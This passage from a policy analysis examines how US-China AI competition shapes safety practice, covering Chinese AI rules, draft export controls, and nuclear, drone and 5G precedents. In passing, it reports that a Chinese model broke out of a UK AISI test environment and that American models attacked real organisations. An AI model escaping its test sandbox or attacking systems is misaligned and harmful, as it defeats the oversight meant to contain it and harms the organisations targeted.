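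In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) explains how he thinks responsible practices spread between companies. When people accept a job at Anthropic because of one of these practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says that once a few have done so, those companies almost always become more interested in the practice, and that the same sometimes happens with customers and the media. He says Anthropic has more influence over others when it is ahead, but admits that being ahead also speeds up the whole field.

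This is Amodei's own account of his company's influence, and he gives no figures. But OpenAI's promise fits it well, because the main competitor matched a new safeguard within days. American companies were competing for staff and reputation, not for sales abroad, and no Chinese company took part.

In his November essay Amodei also asked for a law, since voluntary promises bind only the companies that make them. The law would require risk assessments, testing and audits, and embedded evaluators. It would also limit how fast AI can improve itself and control the pace of frontier AI development as a whole. He still considered a complete stop infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

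### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee to oversee safety. Amodei says the accord calls for steps similar to his embedded evaluators. The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it, although Trump called it "morally binding".

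Trump had dismissed fear of AI as a "hoax" about two weeks earlier, according to The New Indian Express. His administration had since faced news of OpenAI's latest pause, calls for restraint from several chief executives, and a summit with Xi Jinping. Any of these could have changed his approach.

Rivalry with China might even have encouraged the accord. Before the summit, a social media account linked to Chinese state media said that serious talks could begin only after the United States showed that safety rules worked for its own companies. The accord, signed days after Xi's visit, could have been a response, but there is no sign that Trump had the post in mind. The rivalry better explains why the accord is so weak. On the day he signed it, Trump vowed never to "stifle" AI, and under its terms companies are asked to check their work but not to slow down.

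### Where China made the difference

The last column below is a judgement about what would probably have happened if Chinese AI had been years behind.

| Decision | Reason given at the time | Probable result without Chinese competition |
|---|---|---|
| Cancelling the May order and shortening the tests | The lead over China, and jobs | A longer testing period |
| Challenging state AI laws | The race with China, and conflicting rules | A similar order, defended on other grounds |
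| Dropping Anthropic's pledge to pause | Competitors in general | The same change, because of OpenAI |
| Curbing foreign access to Fable and Mythos | The safety of infrastructure | Unclear, though fear of other attackers might have been enough |
| Pausing training and shelving GPT-6.1 Astra | Incidents and failed tests | The same pauses |
| Signing the White House accord | Safety without stifling AI | Unclear, but perhaps stricter terms |

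On this reading, Chinese competition mainly affected how much the government was willing to ask of American companies. The companies responded more to one another and to what their models did. The unclear cases will probably stay unclear unless officials' private discussions become public, because the incidents, the lobbying and the rivalry all intensified in the same few months.

The effect of exports is even harder to find. Trump and Amodei worried about which country would have the most capable AI, and neither justified these decisions by the need to win customers abroad. Sacks came closest, since he defines victory as a world that runs on American technology. A race for capability could have produced much the same record even if neither country had exported any AI.

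## What rivalry with the United States has done to safety in China

China began to regulate AI before ChatGPT existed, and for domestic reasons. *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made* (Sheehan, 2023) traces the first rules to 2017, when the Communist Party turned against ByteDance's news apps because algorithms decided what people read, which the party saw as a threat to its power to set the public agenda. The rules that followed in 2021 required developers to assess the security of certain algorithms and to record in a new registry how they train and deploy them. China finished a second set of rules, on deepfakes and other synthetic content, on November 25, 2022, five days before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Competition with American chatbots therefore can't explain why China regulates AI, though it may explain how strictly.

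### What the 2023 rules test

China's most important AI rules cover generative AI services offered to the public in China and took effect in mid-2023. A developer must register its model with the government and test it before release. According to Sheehan, the developer asks the model thousands of questions about sensitive political and social topics, such as "incitement to subvert state power" and age discrimination. The model must answer at least 90% of them "correctly". The developer must also screen the training data.

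These tests mainly protect the party's control of information. A model asked 2,000 questions passes with 1,800 acceptable answers, but that result is almost no help in estimating how often it would give a patient the wrong dose. A health ministry abroad may have less reason to trust the supplier, because it could receive a model trained to give Beijing's answers.

China has since added rules on other subjects, including labels for AI-generated content, psychological harm to users, and job losses. Some of these rules make AI products safer for Chinese users. Outsiders can easily misread such rules because Mandarin generally uses one word for both "safety" and "security" (Webster 2026, *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*). A Chinese official who promises AI safety may mean censorship, protection from hackers, or keeping AI under human control.

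### How China caught up under these rules

When the 2023 rules took effect, China's best models were far behind American ones, and the tests slowed Chinese companies further. Sheehan writes that some waited several months for regulators to approve a model, while others gave up on generative AI and turned to industrial applications. But by early 2025 DeepSeek's V3 model had shaken Silicon Valley, and Chinese developers had largely caught up. Sheehan concludes that a country can regulate AI and still compete.

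He thinks researchers, capital and computing power matter far more than policy, and that the last two have helped American companies regain some of their lead. He doesn't claim that regulation helped China catch up, but he does think China made its rules easier to live with by issuing narrow regulations quickly, reusing tools from one in the next, and leaving many details to technical standards that companies help to shape. Regulators who had barely understood algorithms in 2022 learned from frequent meetings with companies, and enforcement became more reasonable.

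China's experience shows that developers can catch up under heavy regulation, but it doesn't show whether the rules slowed them down. Suppose Chinese developers cut the gap from 18 months to six under the rules, and would have cut it to four without them. The rules would then have set them back two months, and nobody could tell this from the record. China's tests also mostly concern what a model says about sensitive topics. A rule that kept a model off the market because it was too good at hacking could hurt its developer much more.

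### Looser when behind, stricter when confident

The 2023 rules were less strict than regulators had first intended, and the United States is part of the reason. The Carnegie Endowment's *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (2025) finds that Chinese leaders loosen control of technology when they feel behind and tighten it when they feel strong. It divides the years since 2017 into four periods:

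| Period | How leaders saw China's position | Economy | AI policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 to early 2020 | Catching up | Growth of about 6.5% a year | Heavy investment and few rules |
| 2020 to late 2022 | Largely level with the United States, perhaps ahead in some areas | Growth of 8.4% in 2021, after the first lockdowns | Strict rules on algorithms and deepfakes |
| Late 2022 to early 2025 | Behind, after ChatGPT | Growth of 3.1% in 2022, and high youth unemployment | Softer rules on generative AI |
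| Since early 2025 | Confident again, after DeepSeek's success | Weak | Faster adoption, and promises of better AI laws |

In April 2023 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, published draft rules requiring "truth, accuracy, objectivity, and diversity" in all training data and outputs. Chinese scholars suggested changes, and companies including Baidu lobbied quietly against the strictest provisions. The final version, published in July, was milder. The government also put off plans for a comprehensive AI law. Zhang Linghan, a leading Chinese legal scholar, titled her analysis "Failing to develop is the greatest threat to security."

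China's retreat from the accuracy requirement is the best evidence that rivalry with the United States lowered safety standards there. ChatGPT had shown that Chinese developers were behind, and the American chip controls of October 2022 looked at the time like a possible threat to the industry's survival. The requirement applied to medical advice as much as to politics, so it would also have mattered for product safety. But the practical loss was probably small, because no developer could have met the standard. Regulators would have had to ignore it or ban every model.

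Economic trouble is the main alternative explanation. In 2022 and 2023 China had a property crisis, heavily indebted local governments and street protests against its Covid lockdowns, so its leaders had good reasons to help a promising industry even without American competition. Until 2025, confidence in Chinese technology and the strength of the economy rose and fell together, so it is hard to tell which drove policy.

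If the Carnegie Endowment is right, Beijing and Washington respond to a lead in opposite ways. Trump cancelled his May 2026 order because the United States was ahead and he wanted it to stay ahead. Chinese leaders have been more willing to impose rules when they thought their companies could handle them.

### What Chinese developers promised

In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu, signed voluntary safety commitments drawn up by an industry alliance. They promised to set up safety teams, test their models for dangers and be more open about how they manage risk. In July 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a consultancy, published a framework for managing the risks of frontier models. It defines "red lines" that a model must not cross and "yellow lines" that serve as early warnings.

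The promise of openness is the easiest for outsiders to check, and the companies seem to have done little to keep it. SemiAnalysis found published safety results for very few Chinese models, though its count goes back to 2021 and so includes models released before the promise.

These commitments resemble those that leading developers from several countries had made at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Zhipu signed both. This is some evidence that safety practices spread from one country's companies to another's, which the American examples of copying could not show. But a summit and an industry alliance brought the companies together, so competition for customers may have had little to do with the promises.

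### The draft export controls

On October 16, 2026 the Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) and the Ministry of Science and Technology proposed adding 40 technologies to China's list of banned and restricted technology exports. MOFCOM's *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (Announcement No. 48, 2026) lists 23 in AI, five in biomedicine and 12 in solar power. The ministries want to ban the export of six of the AI technologies and require a licence for the other 17, according to the law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal's *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026).

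The proposed bans cover AI that generates and alters malicious code, and models trained on what China classes as "core data", its most sensitive category. The restricted technologies include AI tools that help find software flaws. They also include the weights, source code and training methods of a large model that meets any one of three conditions, which ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) explains:

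- The developer used at least 10²⁶ calculations to train it. No Chinese model had reached this level by October 20, 2026. The largest had used about a fifth as much.
- It has at least 2 trillion parameters. Four Chinese models did, including Moonshot's Kimi K3.
- It ranks in the world's top ten for overall performance, worldwide use, safety or some other measure. The draft names no ranking body, and rankings often disagree.

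Under the last condition, a developer might need an export licence because it had made its model one of the ten safest in the world.

The first condition shows how one rival can adopt rules from the other. California's SB 53 uses the same figure, as did President Biden's 2023 order on AI, and MOFCOM said that it had consulted international practice. China was proposing to restrict the export of model weights, a control that the United States had already abandoned in May 2025, though it formally repealed the rule only in November 2026.

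### Transferring a model or offering it online

The effect on foreign customers depends on how they get the model. MOFCOM explained the difference in written answers to reporters, which the Chinese technology site IT之家 reproduced:

| How a Chinese model reaches foreign users | Proposed treatment |
|---|---|
| Technology already public through an open release or a research paper | No control |
| New open-source release | Automatic licence, almost at once |
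| Restricted model on the Chinese company's own cloud abroad | Possible automatic licence |
| Restricted model on a foreign customer's servers | Ordinary licence |
| Online access through a website, an app or another company's software | No control |

A foreign health ministry could therefore use a restricted model online without an export licence, but if it signed a contract to run a private copy on its own servers, the Chinese supplier would need permission.

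Leaving online access alone makes sense for public safety because the developer keeps control of its safeguards. The treatment of open releases makes much less sense, because MOFCOM would let a company release a powerful model to everyone in the world almost at once, including people the company could never identify, but would examine a transfer to one known hospital more closely. The proposed ban on malware technology is a stronger protection. However, Jincheng Tongda & Neal suggest that a technology's classification may depend on whether it mainly serves a sensitive use, so a general-purpose model that is also good at hacking might escape the ban.

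Until the final list takes effect, exporters must register transfers of any of the 40 technologies in advance, and must also register transfers already under way. The form mainly records who is exporting what, to whom, for what purpose and at what price. The items MOFCOM lists do not include safety test results, so registration informs the government about exports without checking whether the models are safe.

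By October 22, within a week of the announcement, DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered, released their technology openly and licensed it for use abroad, according to a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster and cited in IT之家's *DeepSeek、MiniMax 已顺利履行登记手续，完成开源和海外授权使用*. The account's operators had an interest in reassuring foreign customers. ChinaTechNews' *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) calls the result an "approval", but Announcement No. 48 requires only registration, and both companies' models were already available abroad.

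ChinaTalk points out that developers have an incentive to rush out large models before the rules become final, because the controls would not apply to technology that is already public. Companies that rush might test less. Automatic licences for open releases should weaken this incentive, but nobody can rely on them while the rules are still a draft.

### Why Beijing wants controls

China's Ministry of Commerce gives safety as its main reason for planning curbs on the country's own AI exports. Its spokesperson said that non-state actors could use AI tools to attack critical infrastructure, defence industries and government systems, and that China wants to "ensure that AI remains under human control", according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026).

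The ministry also denies that it has any particular country in mind. Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026) reports that the ministry describes the revision as routine. But Beijing has used the list against Washington before. In 2020 it added algorithms after the first Trump administration threatened to ban TikTok unless the app's American business was sold.

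Other evidence suggests that Beijing wants to keep valuable technology out of American hands. In July the Financial Times reported that MOFCOM had asked leading companies how to stop Western buyers from acquiring China's advanced technology and best start-ups (Capacity's *China reportedly weighs up AI and chip export controls* (2026)). Meta agreed in December 2025 to buy Manus, a Chinese developer of AI agents that had moved to Singapore, but a Chinese security review led to the deal's reversal. Announcement No. 48 requires a company to register before a foreign owner takes control of listed Chinese technology. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) cites Chinese analysts who mention both national security and "preventing the outflow of core technologies".

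A commentary in the Hong Kong outlet HK01 more bluntly describes the listed technologies as strategic assets and the controls as leverage against Washington, which restricts exports of chips and chip-design software. This is one commentator's opinion, but it explains why the same announcement covers solar cells, which have little to do with keeping AI under human control.

Chinese leaders may not see a conflict between these motives. ChinaTalk quotes a 2020 speech in which Xi Jinping called the protection of intellectual property a matter of national security. Still, fear of cyberattacks best explains the draft's ban on malware technology, and protection of trade secrets best explains its licences for source code and training methods. Neither motive explains why open releases should pass almost automatically, since an open release gives the weights to attackers and competitors alike.

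Competition for users abroad could explain why the draft treats open releases leniently. Webster argues that open models put Chinese technology into products around the world, and may bring customers to China's cloud companies and undercut expensive American services. MOFCOM says it wants to support open-source innovation and give developing countries better access to AI, and it promises extra help for exports to members of WAICO, the cooperation body that China launched in July. If these goals explain the lenient treatment, competition over exports has weakened the draft's protection against misuse.

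If Beijing felt confident in October 2026, the draft fits the pattern that the Carnegie Endowment describes. Chinese start-ups had made significant progress that summer, but they were still about six months behind, and some Chinese developers doubted they would catch up soon. Officials may also feel more confident about keeping the technology China already has than about overtaking the United States.

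### Models that are worse at hacking

Some Chinese developers had begun to limit their models' ability to attack computer systems before the draft rules became final. Tencent reduced the hacking abilities of Hy4 before releasing it in early November 2026. Moonshot took a similar approach with Kimi K3.1 Pro, released in October. According to Ding and Anderson, the recent models from Tencent, Moonshot and Alibaba are also better at defence.

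The proposed ban on malware technology gives companies an obvious reason to reduce their models' hacking abilities, because they can't be sure whether officials would apply it to a general-purpose model that is good at hacking. But the timing suggests that the draft ban was not the only cause. Zhipu reviewed the security of GLM-5.3 and warned organisations about flaws in their systems before releasing the weights in August, two months before the draft. However, companies may have known about the ban in advance, since MOFCOM was already consulting some of them in July.

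Developers also had direct evidence that models could be dangerous. Kimi K3 had broken out of a test environment at UK AISI, American models had attacked real organisations that summer, and CrowdStrike reported in October that hackers were using a DeepSeek model. Yao Shunyu, Tencent's chief AI scientist and formerly of OpenAI, said in November that models' abilities in hacking, and soon in biology, would reach a level "where it's actually possible to do harm."

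The Chinese companies may have been copying American ones as well. Zhipu's warnings in August served the same purpose as Anthropic's early release of Mythos Preview to selected organisations, although Zhipu then released the weights to everyone. If Zhipu was following Anthropic's example, a safeguard spread from one rival country to the other. The resemblance doesn't prove that Zhipu copied Anthropic, because any developer worried about software flaws might think of warning the people affected.

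Foreign customers are a less likely cause, because most gain little from a model that refuses to attack strangers. But a developer might want to look responsible to American cloud providers and regulators. Zhipu offers its models through Amazon's cloud service, and members of Congress want to restrict Chinese models. The commercial pressure to protect the public would then come from companies and officials who can close off a market rather than from ordinary buyers.

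The change should improve public safety somewhat, but users with enough computing power can still restore the missing abilities. Infobae reports that the South China Morning Post doubts the solution will last for this reason. The UK and US institutes could measure the improvement by repeating their Kimi K3 tests on Kimi K3.1 Pro. They could then have testers retrain the model and see how quickly its scores recovered.

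### Why Alibaba kept its weights

Alibaba went further and released the latest version of its flagship, Qwen 4, without downloadable weights. The company can now cut off dangerous users, which is better for public safety, but it can also cut off ordinary customers, which gives them less reason to trust it as a supplier. Ding and Anderson report the decision alongside the cuts in hacking abilities but quote no explanation from Alibaba.

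The draft rules didn't require this decision, since open releases would qualify for an automatic licence, but they do make online access simpler because it needs no licence. MOFCOM had also consulted Alibaba about whether foreign users should be able to download weights, so the company may have been responding to official pressure that outsiders could not see.

Money is at least as good an explanation. A company that gives its weights away can win users quickly, but other companies can then host the model and keep the revenue. Alibaba has its own cloud business and can earn more from a popular model if customers can get it only from Alibaba. Customer demand is a reason to keep releasing weights, since the companies that told Congress why they use Chinese models valued being able to adapt them. Shivam (2026), in *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem*,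 notes that Indian businesses that rely on Alibaba and DeepSeek now face uncertainty about future releases.

Alibaba's future releases could help separate these motives. If Alibaba publishes Qwen 4's weights once a newer model replaces it, the company was probably protecting sales. If it keeps publishing weights for models that are weak at hacking but withholds them for models that are better at hacking and have similar commercial value, safety or government pressure becomes a more likely explanation.

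### Safeguards at home and abroad

Chinese and foreign users may get the same model with different safeguards. A service in China must meet registration, testing and censorship rules, and users of Chinese platforms go through several layers of identity checks and surveillance. A foreigner who downloads the weights avoids nearly all of this. Webster points out that the model's political training remains, because it is part of the weights. So a foreign health ministry may get the slanted answers without the monitoring that could catch someone misusing the model.

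This difference may also make Beijing more relaxed about open weights. Webster doubts that Beijing will restrict open weights out of fear of dissidents, because it already controls what people in China can say online, and running the most capable models at full capacity can require hardware worth millions of dollars. He thinks the threat of cyberattacks on Chinese interests is more likely to lead to restrictions. Beijing has less reason to act on harm that falls only on foreigners.

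The proposed controls could instead make the models sold abroad less dangerous than those used in China. The list covers exports, so a company could keep a model with strong hacking abilities for approved users in China and sell a weaker one abroad. Charles Li of TeamT5 says that Beijing increasingly views these abilities as strategic assets. People outside China would still have to worry about what the Chinese state did with the stronger model.

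It is hard to say how large these differences are in practice. CAISI tested GLM-5.2's downloaded weights but not Zhipu's online service. A researcher could put the same questions to a developer's Chinese app, its service for foreign customers and its downloaded weights. If the Chinese app blocked more cyberattack requests than the other two, domestic rules would probably be the cause. If it blocked more political questions but handled cyberattack requests the same way, the extra controls would protect the party rather than the public.

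Future Chinese rules may do more to protect foreign users. In early November 2026 the National Development and Reform Commission, China's main economic planning agency, said it was speeding up new safety standards for AI developers. One of its officials said China intends to build security measures into the development process. Safeguards trained into a model would go abroad with its weights, unlike the filters and identity checks on a Chinese website. A determined user could still remove the trained-in safeguards with further training.

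## What earlier export rivalries did to safety

Sellers of nuclear plants, armed drones and 5G networks could win customers by asking buyers fewer questions than their rivals did, or by offering more security. American and Chinese AI suppliers face a similar choice now. Safety fell in the nuclear and drone rivalries when sellers had not agreed on limits. In the 5G rivalry, governments made security a condition of sale, mostly because they distrusted China, Huawei's home country.

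### Nuclear fuel plants

Uranium enrichment and reprocessing serve nuclear power stations but can also produce material for bombs. Enrichment raises the share of uranium that can sustain a chain reaction, and reprocessing extracts plutonium from used fuel. A country with either kind of plant depends less on foreign fuel suppliers, so it may want one even if it doesn't want weapons.

American companies won about 85% of nuclear reactor export orders up to 1972 but only 42% in the next few years, according to GAO, the audit office of the US Congress. Their main competitors came from France and West Germany, which could attract buyers by offering fuel technology that the US government was trying to keep from spreading. In 1975 West Germany agreed to supply Brazil with enrichment and reprocessing technology as well as reactors. France contracted to build a reprocessing plant at Chashma in Pakistan.

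After India exploded a nuclear device in May 1974, the US secretary of state, Henry Kissinger, began to bring the nuclear suppliers together. The National Security Archive's *Declassified Documents Show Henry Kissinger's Major Role in the 1974 Initiative* (2014) reports that State Department advisers feared new nuclear states, or even smaller groups, could threaten the United States itself. They expected this to force a costly reorganisation of American defences. The pressure for safer exports therefore came from a seller that feared for its own security, not from buyers.

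The suppliers finished negotiating guidelines in November 1975, according to the archive's summary of a State Department memorandum, *Nuclear Suppliers Guidelines* (Springsteen, 1975). In January 1978, 15 governments, including the United States, the Soviet Union, France and West Germany, announced that they would follow a common text. In letters published in the International Atomic Energy Agency's *Communication Received from Certain Member States* (1978), every government gave as one reason the need to "remove safeguards and non-proliferation assurances from the field of commercial competition".

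Under these Nuclear Suppliers Group guidelines, a supplier should sell items on an agreed list only if the buyer:

- formally promises not to use them for any nuclear explosive;
- protects the material and plants against theft and unauthorised use;
- accepts IAEA safeguards, meaning inspections and accounting, on what it receives;
- accepts the same terms for enrichment, reprocessing and heavy-water plants that it builds with the supplier's technology;
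- agrees not to use a supplied enrichment plant, or a copy of one, to enrich uranium above 20% without the supplier's consent.

These terms set a real minimum standard. GAO had found no required international standards even for protecting nuclear material from theft. But the guidelines called only for "restraint" in selling enrichment and reprocessing plants, the most dangerous items.

The inspections also covered only what a country had imported or copied. A buyer could open its imported reactor to inspectors and build a separate plant that they never saw. The Soviet Union, Poland, Czechoslovakia and East Germany wanted suppliers to insist on inspections of all a buyer's nuclear activities, but France would not agree. According to the National Security Archive, France made the group possible but also weakened its guidelines to what every member would accept. France had reactors to sell,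 but it had also stayed outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so commerce may not have been its only motive.

The suppliers stopped meeting until 1991 because they could not settle this disagreement. Meanwhile, Pakistan was secretly buying ordinary industrial parts that the guidelines did not cover. Britain had evidence of this as early as 1976, but without a forum, Britain needed several years to arrange controls with other suppliers. In November 1978, Britain and the United States appealed to other members to help delay Pakistan's programme, according to the Wilson Center.

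Pressure on the two original deals had mixed results. A British Foreign Office file from 1977, *Pages 56-59 from FCO 66927* (2023), describes France as willing to cancel its contract with Pakistan, while West Germany and Brazil refused to drop the sensitive parts of theirs. France pulled out in 1978. In *Persuading Countries to Forgo Nuclear Fuel Making*, Cleary argues that the results were mixed partly because Washington often put other interests first, and partly because American diplomacy could rarely change the buyers' reasons for wanting fuel plants.

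The Cold War did not prevent an agreement. The Soviet Union and its allies asked for stricter terms than the group adopted, and the hardest disputes were between the United States and allies that competed with it for sales. The United States and China are strategic rivals as well as commercial ones, so an agreement between them on AI exports would have to overcome both problems.

### Armed drones

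The Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) is a voluntary 1987 agreement to limit the spread of missiles and drones. Its 35 members apply a "strong presumption of denial" to exports in "Category I", which covers missiles and drones that can carry at least 500 kilograms for at least 300 kilometres. China is not a member.

Chinese companies sold armed drones to several countries that could not get them from the United States. They may have signed contracts for more than 200 CH-4 and Wing Loong II drones, mostly with buyers in the Middle East. These buyers wanted them quickly and cheaply, and some later complained that the drones were unreliable.

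In July 2020 the Trump administration announced that it would treat drones with a top speed below 800 kilometres an hour as Category II, the less restricted category under the Missile Technology Control Regime. This exempted them from the presumption that exports would be denied (Congressional Research Service, 2021). The change covered the American Predator, Reaper and Global Hawk. The United States made the change alone, in a year when the regime's members held no meetings.

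The United States went further in September 2025, when the State Department said it would judge requests for long-range drones as it does requests for fighter aircraft. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Reinterprets MTCR Rules to Fast Track Drone Sales* cites a Reuters report that the change could allow the sale of more than 100 MQ-9 Reapers to Saudi Arabia.

The administration's explanation is the most direct evidence that Chinese sales caused the change. The White House press secretary said in 2020 that the old standards gave "an unfair advantage to countries outside of the MTCR" and left allies with inferior technology, according to The Washington Times (2020). One market analyst told FlightGlobal that American policy had "forced" Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates to buy Chinese drones. General Atomics had tried to compete with a Predator that stayed within the limits, but only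 the Emirates bought it, in small numbers. Another analyst said that Washington generally has to "lose a piece of the market" before it changes such rules.

There are several reasons to doubt this explanation:

- American manufacturers had lobbied for years to sell large drones to more countries, as Arms Control Association's *U.S. Reinterprets MTCR Rules* reports. Summers (2020), in *In Victory for Lobbyists, Trump Administration Loosens Drone Export Rules*, gives them and foreign governments credit for the change.
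- Rachel Stohl of the Stimson Center, a research organisation, argued that looser rules would not win back markets that Chinese or Israeli companies already dominated, and that demand was moving towards smaller drones outside Category I anyway. Luxembourg Forum's *U.S. Reinterprets MTCR Rules* quotes her. If she was right, competition with China was a poor reason for the change, though officials could still have believed in it.
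- Christopher Ford, the State Department official responsible for the policy, denied that it broke with the regime at all. He argued in New Paradigms Forum's *The New U.S. Policy on UAS Exports Under the MTCR* that a presumption is not a ban, and that a good enough reason can overcome it.

The lobbying and the Chinese sales probably both led Washington to loosen its rules. Manufacturers would have wanted more foreign customers anyway, so that alone doesn't explain why officials agreed when they did. Chinese sales weakened the best argument for refusing a sale, which was that it stopped the buyer from getting armed drones. Israeli sales would have weakened that argument too, so Washington might eventually have loosened its rules even without China.

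The rivalry clearly lowered the standard. The resulting harm is harder to estimate, because a country that already flies Chinese drones may do little extra damage with American ones. Stohl worried more that other exporters would now feel free to ignore the limits too.

The United States relaxed its restraint where other people would bear most of the risk, but kept it where a sale might endanger its own secrets. The Arms Control Association notes, for example, that Washington had not supplied large drones to Ukraine for fear that Russia would capture the technology.

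### Huawei and 5G networks

Huawei of China, Ericsson of Sweden and Nokia of Finland dominate the supply of equipment that connects phones to mobile networks. None is American, so the United States mainly urged its allies not to buy from China rather than selling them competing equipment.

Ordinary competition had done little for telecoms security. The British government's *UK Telecoms Supply Chain Review Report* (Department for Digital, Culture, Media & Sport, 2019) called the result a market failure. Customers cared more about cost and quality than about security, and network operators did not bear the full cost of a security failure. Operators also found it hard to write and enforce security terms in contracts. Huawei led the British market despite engineering practices that, according to the review, "may have achieved good commercial outcomes" but led to poor security.

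Britain knew about these practices because an evaluation centre in Banbury had inspected Huawei's products and code since 2010. Huawei owned the centre, but its staff had high-level security clearance. From 2014 a board chaired by the head of Britain's cybersecurity agency supervised it.

The *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2020* describes "serious and systematic defects" in Huawei's engineering. In 2019 the centre found critical flaws in equipment that connects homes to broadband, and British operators had to take emergency measures. Huawei fixed the flaws but introduced another major fault. Britain's cybersecurity agency then required the company to rewrite the code completely. The agency attributed the defects to poor basic engineering and did not believe that the Chinese state had caused any of them.

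Huawei had promised to spend $2 billion over five years on improving its software engineering. The *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2021* found sustained progress on individual faults but "no overall improvement" in quality. So Huawei, while under close inspection and at risk of losing a valuable market, fixed the faults inspectors pointed out without getting much better at avoiding new ones. This counts against the commercial argument's premise that suppliers respond to lost sales with safer products, although Huawei may have needed more time.

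The board also found no evidence of a California effect. Huawei claimed that its British 5G base stations came from a global product line, but the board had seen nothing to confirm this. Britain's four mobile operators were using five different versions.

Governments responded to Huawei in different ways:

| Government | Decision |
|---|---|
| United Kingdom | Kept Huawei out of the most sensitive networks, then banned it from the 5G rollout in 2020, with seven years for operators to stop using its equipment |
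| United States | Stopped approving new Huawei and ZTE equipment in 2022 |
| Germany | Banned Chinese components from future 6G networks |
| Other EU members | Followed voluntary EU advice of 2020 unevenly; some kept Huawei because replacing it would cost too much |

The British ban is weak evidence that poor engineering loses sales. Britain had known about the defects for years and kept buying the equipment. The oversight board took no part in the 2020 decision, which followed US sanctions that had forced Huawei to replace American components. The board expected the new products to be harder to check. Distrust of China and the effects of the sanctions may have mattered more than the quality of the code.

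Price and politics continued to protect Huawei elsewhere in Europe. Free Malaysia Today's *EU’s plan to phase out high-risk tech draws fire from China’s Huawei* (2026) reports that in January 2026 the European Commission proposed requiring the removal of high-risk suppliers and giving mobile operators 36 months to replace key components. The heads of 17 European operators warned that the cost could drain the money they needed for 5G and 6G, according to *Cybersecurity Rules Shouldn't Undermine Europe's 5G, 6G Buildout* (2026) in Science and Technology Daily, an official Chinese newspaper that welcomed the warning. EU governments then asked for a more flexible deadline.

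Late in November those governments reportedly dropped a plan to let the EU name whole countries as cybersecurity risks, because they feared economic retaliation from Beijing (Politico, cited in Kitson, 2026, *EU withdraws plan to designate countries such as China*). They kept the power to ban equipment from individual companies, so Huawei could still be banned. A buyer that wants to punish an unsafe supplier may therefore have to pay for replacement equipment and could also face retaliation from the supplier's government.

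Britain tightened security rules for every supplier. The 2019 review proposed requirements that operators would have to impose on all their vendors, and Parliament later gave these requirements legal force. The oversight board's 2021 report says the cybersecurity agency expected the law to improve all vendors' equipment, but that was a forecast. Excluding Huawei also left Britain more dependent on Ericsson and Nokia. *Advisory Council Independent Report*, from 2024, warns that relying on so few vendors makes British networks more vulnerable.

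### Four conditions compared

| Condition | Nuclear fuel plants | Armed drones | 5G equipment | AI models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who bears the harm? | Other countries, including the exporters | Mostly people the buyer attacks | The buyer's country, more than the network operator | The buyer and its users for errors and leaks; anyone for misuse |
| Can buyers see the defect? | The danger is a feature some buyers want | The danger is the product's purpose | Only with long access to the code | Some defects, with good tests; hidden triggers rarely |
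| How many suppliers? | 15 governments in the group | Several, with China outside the regime | Three dominant companies | Many companies, mostly in two countries |
| Did they agree on a minimum standard? | Yes, with large gaps | Yes, but without China | No, though Britain imposed one | No binding one between the two countries |

Where the harm would fall largely explains who asked for safety. Nuclear exporters feared that the resulting weapons could one day threaten them, so they restrained one another. Insecure 5G equipment would harm the buyer's country, so the buyer's government intervened. The likely victims of armed drones had no influence over the buyer or the seller.

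Better information would have helped only in the 5G case. Pakistan already knew what a reprocessing plant could do. AI resembles 5G equipment when a health ministry worries that a model will recommend the wrong doses, but a model that is good at hacking is more like the reprocessing plant, because some customers will choose it for that ability.

Having few suppliers helped safety by making it possible for fifteen governments to meet and agree on a text. But it hurt safety in the 5G market, where there were only three large companies and buyers found it expensive to reject any of them.

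The two agreements suggest that who signs matters more than how strict the text is. The nuclear guidelines were weak but covered the main exporters on both sides of the Cold War. The drone limits were stricter on paper but began to weaken once buyers had a capable supplier that hadn't signed. However, three cases are too few to show how much each of the four conditions contributed. A recent explosion had also frightened the nuclear exporters, while the drone exporters had no similar scare.

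### Where AI differs

Copying a dangerous AI model costs almost nothing, and an open-weight model can reach every country on the day of its release. By contrast, a reprocessing plant takes years to build, so work at Chashma could stop when France withdrew. The Saudi order for Reapers would need more than 100 separate aircraft.

This makes a single careless supplier much more harmful. Suppose 15 suppliers each have a 95% chance of refusing to provide a dangerous technology, independently of one another. If each supplier that agrees builds one plant, the expected number of new plants is 0.75 (15 × 0.05). If the technology is an open-weight model, there is a 54% chance that at least one supplier will release it (1 − 0.95¹⁵ ≈ 0.54), and then anyone could get it even if all the other suppliers refused.

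The nuclear guidelines tried to deal with copying by applying the same terms to plants that a buyer built with transferred technology. The AI equivalent would be to apply the developer's conditions to every altered or distilled version of its model. But a nuclear plant stays in one place, where inspectors can visit it, while a copied model could be on any sufficiently powerful computer.

A developer that sells online access to its AI model can cut off a customer at once, so it has more control over misuse than any seller of a reactor, drone or base station had, as long as nobody steals the model.

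Customers can also leave an AI supplier more easily than European operators can leave Huawei. If a health ministry found that its AI assistant gave wrong doses, it could switch models without replacing physical equipment, although it would have to test the new model and perhaps rebuild the application. Competition should therefore improve product safety more in AI than it did in 5G, as long as buyers notice the errors.

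But testers of AI models have much less time. The Banbury centre had about 39 staff and completed 42 product evaluations in 2019, after nine years of studying one company's equipment. Even then, the oversight board could give only limited assurance about products that stay in networks for years. AI developers release new models several times a year, so a similarly thorough evaluation might not be finished until customers had moved on to the next model.

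## Whether importers or the two exporters can set a minimum standard

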